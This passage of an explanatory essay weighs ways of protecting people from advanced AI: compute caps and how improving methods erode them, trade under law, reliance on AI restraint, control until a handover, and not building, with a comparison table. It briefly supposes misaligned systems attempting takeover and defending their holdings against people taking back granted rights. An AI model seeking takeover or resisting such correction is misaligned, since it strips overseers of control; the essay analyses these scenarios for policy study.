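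A cap on computation would also become less effective over time. Suppose governments set the cap at a hundredth of the computation a dangerous system needs. It would stop protecting people in less than seven years if better methods halved that need every year, and in about 13 years if they halved it every two years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, at first in large data centres and eventually in ordinary businesses. The exhaustion claim therefore applies to limits on people too. A government with the power to inspect every business's computers could also abuse that power.

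Supporters of a limit can reply that it would slow the discovery of better methods, since much of that research also uses a great deal of computing. The limit would be useful even if it lasted only long enough for researchers to learn how to align or verify more capable systems. If someone broke the limit, the authorities might still find the new system and shut it down before it was out of control. In the meantime, though, people would miss out on benefits, including cures that would come too late for some of them.

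### What each course needs

| Course | What has to last | Who has to maintain it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade under law | Working courts and inspections, and enough gain from trade or cost of war to make attack unattractive | Governments, and AI systems that keep to the law | As long as capable AI systems with other aims exist |
| Reliance on restraint | The AI's interest in what people produce | Mostly the AI, though people have to stay productive | As long as the AI is stronger than people |
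| Control until a handover | Control and honest testing, then the systems' good aims | Developers and outside evaluators, then the systems | Until the handover for people, and indefinitely for the systems |
| Not building | A limit on development, and inspections | Every state that could build the system | Until people can build it safely, or for ever |

Trade and restraint both depend on people being useful or dangerous to AI systems. People would probably be less of both to more capable systems, so these two options offer the least protection when people would need it most. A handover is the only option designed to leave people with no further work, but its success depends entirely on one judgement that they may be unable to check. A limit on building AI systems relies on people policing one another, which they have long practice in, but it needs wider cooperation than the other options.

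People could also combine these alternatives. A limit would give researchers more time to verify systems before a handover, and payments backed by law might persuade some misaligned systems to reveal themselves. The order matters because governments can lift a limit later if it turns out to be unnecessary. Salib and Goldstein think people could also take back rights granted too early, since people would unite against AI after a failed takeover. That is plausible while the systems are weak, but taking rights back would be much harder once the systems were strong enough to defend what they owned.
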